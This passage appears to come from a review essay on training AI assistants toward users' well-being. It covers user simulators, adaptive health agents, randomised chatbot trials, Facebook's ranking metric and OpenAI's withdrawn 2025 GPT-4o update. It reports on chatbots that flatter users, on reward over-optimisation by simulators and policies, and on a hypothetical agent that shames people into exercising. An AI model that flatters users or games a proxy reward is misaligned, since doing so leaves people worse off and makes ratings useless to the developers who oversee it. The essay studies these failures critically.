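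The study also tested whether anyone who imitates a patient exaggerates in this way, using data from students whom other researchers had told to fake the after-effects of an injury for money. These students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same totals, while the highest figure for any model was 0.37. The people who pretended to be injured therefore resembled patients more closely than the models did.

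An agent that practises on these simulated patients will rarely meet a depressed person who sleeps well, and may never learn to notice which symptoms are absent. Giving the simulator a real person's questionnaire answers to put into words restored between half and two thirds of the missing variation. This supports Yin and colleagues' plan to build each simulated person from someone's diary. However, the plan also requires knowing what causes a person's symptoms, and a questionnaire records only which symptoms they have.

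### Making simulated people more realistic

One remedy is to make the simulated person harder to win over. In PatientAct, the client's trust in the therapist starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4 and changes by 0.25 or 0.5 after each exchange. Each fact about the client has a threshold, the level of trust needed before the client will reveal it. The client may talk about sleeping badly from the start, but a childhood memory with a threshold of 3.5 stays hidden until trust reaches that level. If the therapist asks about it too soon, the client goes quiet, changes the subject or pushes back. Experts and language models rated these clients as more realistic than earlier simulated clients.

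Abdulhai and colleagues instead trained simulators to stay in character. A language model checks whether each line fits the description of the person, and the simulator earns a reward when it does. This raised consistency by 37.6% for simulated patients and by 58.5% in open-ended conversation. But they define a consistent patient as one who shows the condition throughout the conversation, and they acknowledge that the reward may penalise justified changes of mind. An agent that practised on such patients could give excellent help and see no improvement, so it could not learn what helps, just as it could not from patients who recover at once.

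Turing-RL, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, rewards a simulator for being mistaken for a particular person. A language model sees someone's past messages and two candidate replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score *s* from 1, if the real reply is clearly the human one, to 7, if it would pick the simulated reply. The reward is

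(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

Scores above 5 earn nothing extra, because in early experiments the simulator learned to produce messages that looked more human than those people write.

If a simulator copied a person perfectly, judges would take its reply for the real one half the time. In a test with 360 human judges, they did so 57% of the time in chat and 50% of the time on Reddit. The two simpler simulators scored 49% and 50% in chat, so the extra seven points may be a milder form of the over-optimisation that the cap was meant to prevent. On Reddit, training with the reward brought a clearer gain, from 41% to 50%.

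In Chinese conversations, *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewarded its simulator for sounding human, keeping to its profile and following the conversation.

### Simulators with inner feedback

People often think a reply is poor without saying so. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built user simulators that write a private evaluation before each message. This "latent evaluation state", or LES, includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the assistant followed the instructions. The rating can serve as the assistant's reward without a separate judge.

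The simulators learned from real conversations, but another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplied the private verdicts in the training data by guessing what each user had thought. Naous and colleagues compared the simulators' ratings with real people's ratings of 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.40, depending on the size of the simulator, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for ordinary role-playing models. Even a correlation of 0.40 leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

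They then trained a small assistant with different simulators and measured what share of the requirements it met on a set of real users' tasks. The share rose from 28.8% before training to 41.4% after training on the LES simulator's own ratings, and to 40.5% after training on an ordinary role-playing model's ratings. The choice of simulator therefore accounted for little of the gain. The LES simulator's clearer advantage was that using its own ratings took less than half the computation of using a separate judge. A language model scored the assistants, and no people tried them.

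*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) draws on better information about what users think. The researchers trained their user simulator partly on data from people who had recorded why they sent each message and how they reacted to the reply. They also trained it to show 13 awkward habits of real users, such as shifting their requirements or refusing to clarify. An agent trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 when tested with nine other simulators, compared with 26.1 for an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. When the researchers also turned the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching notes for the agent during training, the average rose to 31.1.

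The agent trained on MIMESIS did better with all nine simulators, which suggests that it had not just learned the quirks of one. But all nine were language models, and they may share faults that people do not have. Phan and colleagues report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of customer-service tasks with people and in 82–84% when the strongest commercial models simulated the users. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with the older GPT-5.2. If the two figures are the same measurement, part of the gap between the results with people and with simulated users comes from using a better agent with the simulated users.

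An assistant can be trained to serve real people better in tasks where success is easy to check. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), 76 people used an assistant that asked questions before producing a result. The trained version's results were closer to a reference than the untrained version's, and people answered 2.8 questions instead of 4.9. The same check isn't possible for the woman in the example, because nobody has a reference for how she should be doing after two months.

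### Matching words is not matching lives

These tests compare what simulated and real people say, how they rate a conversation or how well an agent does with them, but none compares what happens to them afterwards. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), which tests support agents on a varied population of simulated people, acknowledges that it covers only single conversations and does not measure lasting recovery, well-being or changes in behaviour.

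Suppose two simulators produce exactly the messages that the woman would write on all sixty evenings. In the first, being comforted gives her the courage to ask the man what he wants, while in the second it lets her put the question off. Both would pass every test of realism because the messages are the same, but they imply opposite policies. More chat logs would not show which simulator is right, because the events that would show it happen when she is not typing.

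A developer could test a simulator by having it predict how two assistants would change people's well-being over two months, then running the trial with real people. If the predictions held for several pairs of assistants, the developer would have some reason to train on the simulator. None of the simulator studies above includes such a test.

### Agents that adapted to real people

Some agents have learned directly from people over weeks, mostly in health apps. They usually decide when to send a message or which one to send, and they learn from a sensor reading taken within hours. Their designers hope that increasing this near-term reward will improve health later.

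HeartSteps is an app that encourages people to walk. In its first trial, published by Klasnja and colleagues in 2019, 44 adults used the app for six weeks, and at several points each day it chose at random whether to send them a suggestion. A suggestion to go for a walk raised steps in the next half hour by about 24%, but the effect faded as the weeks passed. Later versions replaced the random choice with reinforcement learning. An agent that assumed the first week's effect would last would send far too many messages.

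Piette and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, measured a later outcome that patients care about. They randomised 278 people with chronic back pain to two versions of a ten-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. One group was offered a 45-minute call with a therapist every week. For the other group, an agent used the patients' daily reports to choose each week between a long call, a 15-minute call and a recorded message from the therapist. Three months after the start, the agent's group did no worse on a questionnaire about disability from back pain. At six months, 37% of the agent's group had improved by a meaningful amount, compared with 19% of the group offered weekly calls, and the agent's group had used less than half as much of the therapists' time.

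This is encouraging evidence that an agent can adapt care to people without making the later outcome worse. However, the agent only decided how much contact each patient got, and human therapists provided the therapy. The trial also had no group with a fixed mixture of long and short contacts, so we cannot tell how much of the benefit came from the agent's learning.

### Oralytics and its test bed

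Oralytics sends people messages that encourage them to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its first trial, with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient had a toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the agent decided whether to send a message before the patient's usual brushing time, making 140 decisions per patient.

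The designers could not experiment freely on patients, so they prepared the agent with older data. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes records of 32 people who had brushed with a similar toothbrush for 28 days. Because no one had sent these people messages, the records could show how they brushed but not how a message would change their brushing, and the designers had to make their own assumptions about that effect. Yin and colleagues' diaries would have the same limitation.

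The designers rewarded the agent for the quality of the next brushing session, minus a penalty for sending messages. The penalty accounts for later effects, since a message may help tonight but make the patient more likely to ignore later ones. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) explains that the designers included the penalty when training the agent but judged it by brushing quality alone. Separating the two is good practice, because the penalty is there to help the agent learn and is not part of what the patient wants.

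With only 140 decisions for each person, the agent could not learn much about anyone individually, so it pooled everyone's data into one model, which it updated every Sunday. The probability that it sent a message depended on how likely the message was to help someone in that situation. The designers fixed these rules in advance, including what to do if the software failed, so that other researchers could repeat the trial.

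The trial showed that such an agent can run for months with real patients. It could not show that the agent improved their brushing, because every participant used Oralytics and there was no control group (*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, 2024). Better brushing would not by itself show that their teeth were healthier later. Trella and colleagues planned a randomised second phase to start in 2025.

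### A trial with thousands of people

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest test so far, a 60-day trial called PEARL with 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers. A control group received no extra messages. The other three groups received one a day, in the morning or afternoon, on one of six themes such as planning or the benefits of exercise. For one group the software chose at random, for another it followed a survey about what kept each person from exercising, and for the third an agent learned what worked.

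The agent's reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours, relative to the person's usual number. If someone who normally takes 5,000 steps took 5,500, the reward was 0.1. These are the extra daily steps in the agent's group:

| Compared with | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 |
| Random messages | +218 | no significant difference |
| Messages based on the survey | +238 | no significant difference |

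The messages still helped somewhat after two months, but learning which ones to send no longer had a clear advantage. Lee and colleagues had chosen the two-month result as their main outcome, so reporting only the first month would have given too favourable a picture. Using the survey to choose messages worked no better than chance, perhaps because what stops someone from walking changes from day to day.

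The result has some weaknesses. The main analysis included only 7,711 of the people enrolled, and 86% of them were women. The published description of the agent contradicts itself. Taken literally, its formula means that the agent chose at random 70% or 80% of the time, but another sentence implies that it followed what it had learned 70% or 80% of the time. The trial also measured steps, not whether people felt better or became healthier.

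### Robots and companions

Well-being coaches have less data to work with than activity apps, because no sensor measures well-being. In *A Robotic Positive Psychology Coach to Improve College Students' Wellbeing* (2020), Jeong and colleagues put a small social robot in the dormitory rooms of 35 students, where it led daily exercises from positive psychology. Afterwards the students reported better well-being and mood and more readiness to change. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement might have come from the exercises, the attention or the time of year. The robot delivered set exercises, so the study provides little evidence about what a robot would do if it learned from the students' moods.

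A more recent study with people, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), followed users of a conversational companion over time. They described the clearest benefit from conversations they started in a state they wanted to change. At the end of the study, they rated the companion's help with coping higher than its help with understanding their own emotions. Armstrong's patient also felt more confident just after talking to a chatbot, so ratings like these need checking against something outside the conversation.

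### What a sensor can and cannot protect against

A step count has two advantages over RLVER's emotion score. It measures the person's movement rather than a language model's opinion of the conversation, so the agent cannot raise it by sounding caring. Researchers also have separate evidence that walking more and brushing regularly are good for people. The corresponding evidence for the emotion score is that it correlates with a questionnaire about the client-counsellor relationship.

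However, steps and brushing are a tiny part of well-being. A person could walk an extra 210 steps a day and be lonelier than before, and this would still count as success for the agent. The emotion score is at least meant to measure how someone feels.

The health agents may also have been safe because they could do so little. PEARL's agent chose among six themes and two times of day, and behavioural scientists had written or checked every message, whereas RLVER's agent can write anything. In *MoveMentor*, Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial of an exercise assistant that uses both reinforcement learning and a language model. An agent that wrote its own messages and learned only from a step count might learn to shame people into walking, because the tracker would count those steps like any others.

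## Randomised trials of chatbots and well-being

Developers train chatbots largely on what people like in the moment. To find out whether this leaves people better off, researchers can randomly assign participants to different chatbots, or to no chatbot, and measure their well-being days or weeks later. Because assignment is random, the groups differ at the start only by chance. Most of the chatbots in these trials were ordinary products with altered instructions, not agents trained on a measure of well-being.

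A chatbot's measured effect on well-being depends partly on what researchers compare it with. Suppose well-being rises by 2 points with a candid chatbot, by 1 point with a flattering one and not at all without a chatbot. Researchers would find that the flattering chatbot lowers well-being by 1 point if they compared it with the candid one, but raises it by 1 point if they compared it with no chatbot.

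Most of the effects are small. Researchers often express them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary. If two groups' average scores differ by 0.2 SD, a random member of the better-off group will outscore a random member of the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

### After one conversation

Companion chatbots can ease loneliness immediately. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that a short chat with one helped about as much as talking to another person. People who chatted daily for a week also felt less lonely.

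People may like a chatbot that flatters them, but it can also make them less willing to repair a conflict. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 Americans discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. They instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as justified in half the conversations and as unjustified in the other half. Compared with the participants it sided against, those it sided with felt about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing, on the same length of scale, to repair the conflict by apologising, doing something to make things better or changing something about themselves. They rated the replies 9% higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher.

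Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in the place of someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Reading a reply that took their side lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by more than a point. When they wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read such a reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. People trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

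Willingness to apologise is not the same as well-being, and some people in the real quarrels may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured intentions within minutes of the chat and did not check later whether people had made up or come to depend on the chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the article's preprint that they chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people. More than half of those recruited for the live chat could not take part, mostly because they had no similar conflict to discuss.

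There was also no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from being criticised. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This qualifies the earlier result but doesn't overturn it, because blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise.

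Ibrahim and colleagues did find that sycophancy affected how people thought about confiding in others. In a separate experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots, then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected that making themselves understood would take more effort (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through (0.26 SD). The woman who asks an assistant about her partner every evening might also feel less need to ask him.

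### Two to three weeks after taking advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, then followed up after they had had time to act on any advice. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth discussed hobbies. The advice groups differed in whether the chatbot had extra safety instructions, whether it aimed for practical suggestions and whether it could see personal information about the user.

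About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had. However, people do not follow all AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

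Luettgau and colleagues combined ten measures, including the WHO-5 and PANAS, into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, which is indistinguishable from zero. In each group, about 6–8% of people had depression or anxiety that had worsened past a clinical threshold.

These results show that advice was no better for people than a chat about hobbies. Because every participant used a chatbot, the results cannot show whether both conversations helped a little or neither did. The treatment was also a single 20-minute conversation, and few things that short would produce a measurable gain three weeks later.

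People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not. But this was also true in the hobby group, where the advice was not about personal problems. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

Access to personal information made a small difference that cannot be explained in this way, because the researchers assigned access at random. It raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Later well-being was 0.05 higher among people who received the more personal advice than among those who received less personal advice, but the first group did no better than the hobby group.

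The trial provides little evidence about people in a crisis. Few participants had serious problems, and a second model screened every reply and replaced those it judged harmful. On later review, 0.09% of the chatbot's replies were potentially harmful.

### Three weeks of agreement

In their longest experiment, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day. The software erased each conversation afterwards, so the chatbot could not draw on earlier ones.

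People consistently felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the others. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent no less time with others, but the chatbot seems to have changed the standard by which they judged other people. Users of the neutral chatbot felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. For users of the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction.

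Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and say which they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mainly because they found it easy to talk to and felt that it understood them. Those who preferred the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A developer who relied on such choices would release the sycophantic chatbot, which left people less satisfied with their social lives.

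The effect is small, and the researchers classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be confirmed in another trial. Social satisfaction is also only one part of well-being.

### Four weeks of warmth

A chatbot can please people by being friendly without agreeing with them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to form a relationship with it. They identified a pattern, called a steering vector, in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model. Adding the pattern made the model joke more, claim feelings and experiences of its own, and show more interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model more formal. The researchers could set the strength precisely, like a drug dose, and used five settings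 from −1 to +1.

They had 2,028 UK adults talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also assigned people at random to discuss either emotional topics or politics. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of the warmer versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
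| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) | Little change |
| Mood after a conversation | 2.5 | Fell with the warmer versions |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with the warmer versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with the warmer versions |

People enjoyed the warmer versions more, but the gap narrowed over the trial, so ratings from the first session alone would have exaggerated it. With each session, the warmer versions became less engaging by 0.17 points and the colder ones more engaging by 0.19. If both trends had continued, the colder versions would have caught up about eleven sessions after the trial ended. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like warmer behaviour in the long run.

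Participants filled in questionnaires, including the WHO-5 and a loneliness scale, before and after the month. The warmer versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 SD) or social health (0.04 SD). But people who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 SD).

Kirk and colleagues compared the trial's participants with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, to see whether emotional conversations had made people worse off or merely failed to help. A month later, the people in the separate study had about the same emotional health as those who had discussed emotional topics all month, while those who had discussed politics all month were doing better. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. This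 comparison is weaker evidence than those within the trial because they did not assign people to the two studies at random.

People may also come to want a chatbot more while liking it less, as happens in some addictions. About 23% of participants showed this pattern, becoming sadder when conversations ended while their enjoyment fell. The warmer versions led to roughly one extra case of this pattern for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics.

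The first estimate is shaky because it comes from a one-sided test with a p-value of .025. The sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect ordinary reluctance to say goodbye. But people who had used the warmer versions expressed more interest in future AI companionship, by 5.8 points out of 100.

Engagement and attachment were highest at a warmth setting of +0.5, while +1 put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a setting of about +0.28. Developers who increase warmth a little and watch the ratings could therefore end up near the level that produces the most attachment.

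### Voice, topic and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI as part of a project that also analysed ChatGPT's platform data. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also randomised the topic. Some people answered personal questions, such as what they were grateful for, some discussed impersonal subjects, and the rest chose for themselves.

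In regressions that adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, people who used the neutral and expressive voices ended slightly less lonely than people who used text (by 0.04 and 0.03 respectively). The voice users were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.07 and 0.11). Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness than a free choice of topic (0.03) but less dependence (0.06).

The adjustment for time makes even these results harder to interpret as effects of the random assignment. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with the text version, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive voice, so the version they were given probably affected how long they used it. Someone who talks for six minutes a day may be typical of the voice group, while someone who types for six minutes may be an unusually keen user of text. Comparing them brings back differences between people that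 random assignment was meant to remove.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels. The researchers did not randomise time spent, so this is a correlation. For example, someone who fell out with a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and so used the chatbot more.

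On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month. Every participant used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain these changes.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI away from participants, which avoided the problem of time spent. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Most participants used AI for practical tasks. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations.

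Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also interacted with people in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt more supported (0.10 SD), with no significant change in working hours. The groups did not differ significantly in emotional state or on broader measures of well-being.

Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. People in the fourteen-day group also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 SD each, although these differences had not been significant at the end of the break.

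One explanation is that people ask ChatGPT for help they would otherwise get from other people. When the fourteen-day group described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned asking a person something they would normally have asked an AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. But 42% reported little or no change.

One weakness of the trial is that 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey of the trial period, but only 74% of the one-day group did. By a rough calculation, the effect of 0.10 SD would disappear if dropouts from the one-day group had become about 0.4 SD less lonely than those who stayed, and dropouts from the fourteen-day group had resembled those who stayed. That is possible but would be a large difference, and the results were similar when Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for dropouts.

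Participants knew which group they were in, and those who completed the fourteen days received an $80 bonus, compared with about $6 for the single day. But if the money had simply cheered people up, their emotional state should have improved too. Among people in the fourteen-day group who completed the final survey, 81% had fully kept to the rules. Zhao and colleagues also changed their main statistical model after registering their plan, though they report that the planned kind of analysis gave similar results.

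The later effect of 0.16 SD is less certain because fewer people answered that survey (the paper gives the number as both 442 and 433). The fourteen-day group also said they were still using AI less, so the effect may reflect continued lower use rather than a lasting benefit of the break. But the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use.

The trial also gives some reason to doubt that Fang and colleagues' correlation shows the effect of each extra minute of use. If more minutes a day cause more loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, but the benefit did not depend on people's usual daily use. It was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer.

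These people had chosen to use ChatGPT every day, yet they were slightly less lonely without it. Regular use is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is good for someone's social life. ChatGPT may still have benefited them in ways the trial did not measure, and Zhao and colleagues do not recommend giving up AI. They also recruited only people who would stop using ChatGPT in return for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who relied on it most.

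### Chatbots designed to help

The clearest benefits come from chatbots built to improve well-being. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot talks with people about their mood and then suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. They assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to wait for access. Students with the app used it on about 3.5 days a week.

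By the sixth week, the students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, by 0.33 SD. The gain included more calm, which PANAS does not measure, but vigour did not increase significantly. Loneliness fell in both groups, slightly faster among students with the app. Their flourishing scores held steady, while the other group's fell slightly. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

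Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. Students on the waiting list were given no other activity, so the benefit might come from having any new activity or from expecting to improve. Most of the significant results had p-values between .02 and .05, and with so many outcomes, one or two could be due to chance.

Therapy chatbots have reduced symptoms in people who started with worse mental health. A 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built to treat mental health problems, included 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those given the chatbot for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list, and were still doing better after eight weeks. For depression, the difference was more than 0.8 SD. This trial also compared the chatbot only with a waiting list, so it does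 not show how the chatbot compares with a human therapist or another app.

### Does the length of follow-up explain the disagreement?

The table puts the trials in order of how long after the start the researchers took their last measurement.

| Trial | Last measurement | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, flattery | Same session | A critical chatbot | Less willing to repair a conflict |
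| Luettgau and colleagues, advice | 2–3 weeks | A chat about hobbies | No difference in well-being |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery | 3 weeks | A neutral chatbot | Less satisfied with social interactions |
| Kirk and colleagues, warmth | 4 weeks | A colder chatbot | No difference in emotional or social health |
| Fang and colleagues, voice | 4 weeks | Text | Slightly less lonely |
| Zhao and colleagues, a 14-day break from AI | About 4 weeks | A one-day break | Less lonely |
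| Cachia and colleagues, Flourish | 6 weeks | No app | More positive feelings |
| Therabot | 8 weeks | A waiting list | Fewer symptoms |

The extra appeal of Kirk and colleagues' warmer chatbots shrank over the month, and the hobby group's advantage in Luettgau and colleagues' trial disappeared within three weeks. A test that ends with the first conversation will therefore tend to overstate such effects.

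The trials' comparison groups explain their conflicting results better than the length of follow-up does. The Flourish and Therabot trials compared the chatbot with a waiting list, while the trials of warm and flattering chatbots compared them with other chatbots that may have been just as useful. If chatbots helped only at first, the longest trials should have found the least benefit, but they found the most.

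The chatbot's purpose probably matters too. Flourish prompts people to do things with others, whereas an ordinary assistant can give them less reason to ask others for help. None of these trials directly compared the two kinds of chatbot, so this is a guess.

The results also differ partly because researchers measured different outcomes. Giving up AI reduced loneliness without changing broader well-being, and Flourish increased positive feelings without reducing anxiety. A developer who looked only at the WHO-5 could miss a change in a user's social life.

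A chatbot that people like can also be good for them, as with Flourish, which students used more often than they had to. But liking is an unreliable way to choose between chatbots. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people at first preferred the sycophantic chatbot, and choosing it would have left them less satisfied with their social interactions. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial at first preferred the warmer chatbots, but choosing those would have made no measurable difference to their well-being.

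## Evidence from deployed systems

None of the chatbot trials followed people for more than eight weeks. Products run for years and have millions of users, so their records could reveal harms that are too slow or too rare for a trial to find. But a company mostly sees what people click, what they type and whether they come back, not how their lives are going.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

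In 2018 Facebook built a proxy for well-being into the system that orders posts in its News Feed. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs the metric from the company's public statements. (Facebook is one of the organisation's funders.)

Studies of social media linked active use, such as chatting with friends, to higher well-being, and scrolling without interacting to envy and lower well-being. Mark Zuckerberg cited this research when he changed the goal of Facebook's product teams from finding relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions".

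To turn that goal into a number, Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found most meaningful, on Facebook or elsewhere. It used their answers to train a model that predicted which posts would lead to meaningful interactions. The News Feed then placed posts with higher scores nearer the top. A cousin's wedding photos you would probably comment on could now outrank a video you would watch without commenting.

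The panel's answers shaped the predictions, but users had no say in whether this was the right goal. Facebook also inferred the link to well-being from earlier studies, which had not tested its metric.

Facebook estimated that changes to its video product cut the time people spent on the platform by about 5% in late 2017, or 50 million hours a day. People may have put that time to better use, but Partnership on AI found no public evaluation of the effect on well-being. YouTube also lost engagement when it penalised clickbait, but regained it within a few months, so a test lasting only a few weeks would have made the change look like a failure.

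In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, from internal documents, how Facebook had weighted different reactions to a post. A like earned the post 1 point, a reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30, before adjustments for factors such as how close the person reacting was to the poster. With those weights, a post with 100 likes scores 100, while one that starts an argument with ten substantial comments scores 300. Facebook's researchers warned that the metric rewarded outrage, and that publishers and political parties were posting more divisive material as a result. Manheim and Garrabrant would call the publishers' response adversarial failure. There was probably causal failure too, since a comment written in anger is unlikely to bring the benefits of chatting with a friend.

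Facebook replied that its ranking change was not the source of political divisions, which had been growing for decades before the company existed. A later experiment gives this some support. Guess and colleagues, working with Facebook's parent company, gave some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on Facebook, but their political attitudes did not become significantly more or less polarised. The experiment could not show how the metric had affected publishers, because they kept writing for the ranked feed that everyone else saw. It also tested the whole ranking system rather than the 2018 change, and mainly measured political outcomes.

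### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down, the kind of feedback that Williams and colleagues had simulated. It also changed how OpenAI used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

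Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 7 points and a flattering one 5, while users' thumbs give them 5 and 9. If the thumbs make up a share *w* of the total reward, the two replies earn

candid: 7 − 2w  flattering: 5 + 4w.

A flattering reply scores higher than a candid one once *w* is above one third. Suppose three changes each raise the effective share by 12 percentage points. With any one or two of them, the candid reply still scores higher, but all three bring the share to 36% and the policy learns to flatter. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

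OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so we don't know how much they contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

OpenAI's checks before release had missed the change. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they used it. Training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs up, so good ratings were likely whether or not the model helped anyone. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later said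 this decision was wrong.

OpenAI took about two days after the update's release to recognise the problem, partly from users' feedback. The same users' ratings had probably helped to cause the problem, but written complaints can identify faults that don't show up in thumbs-up ratings.

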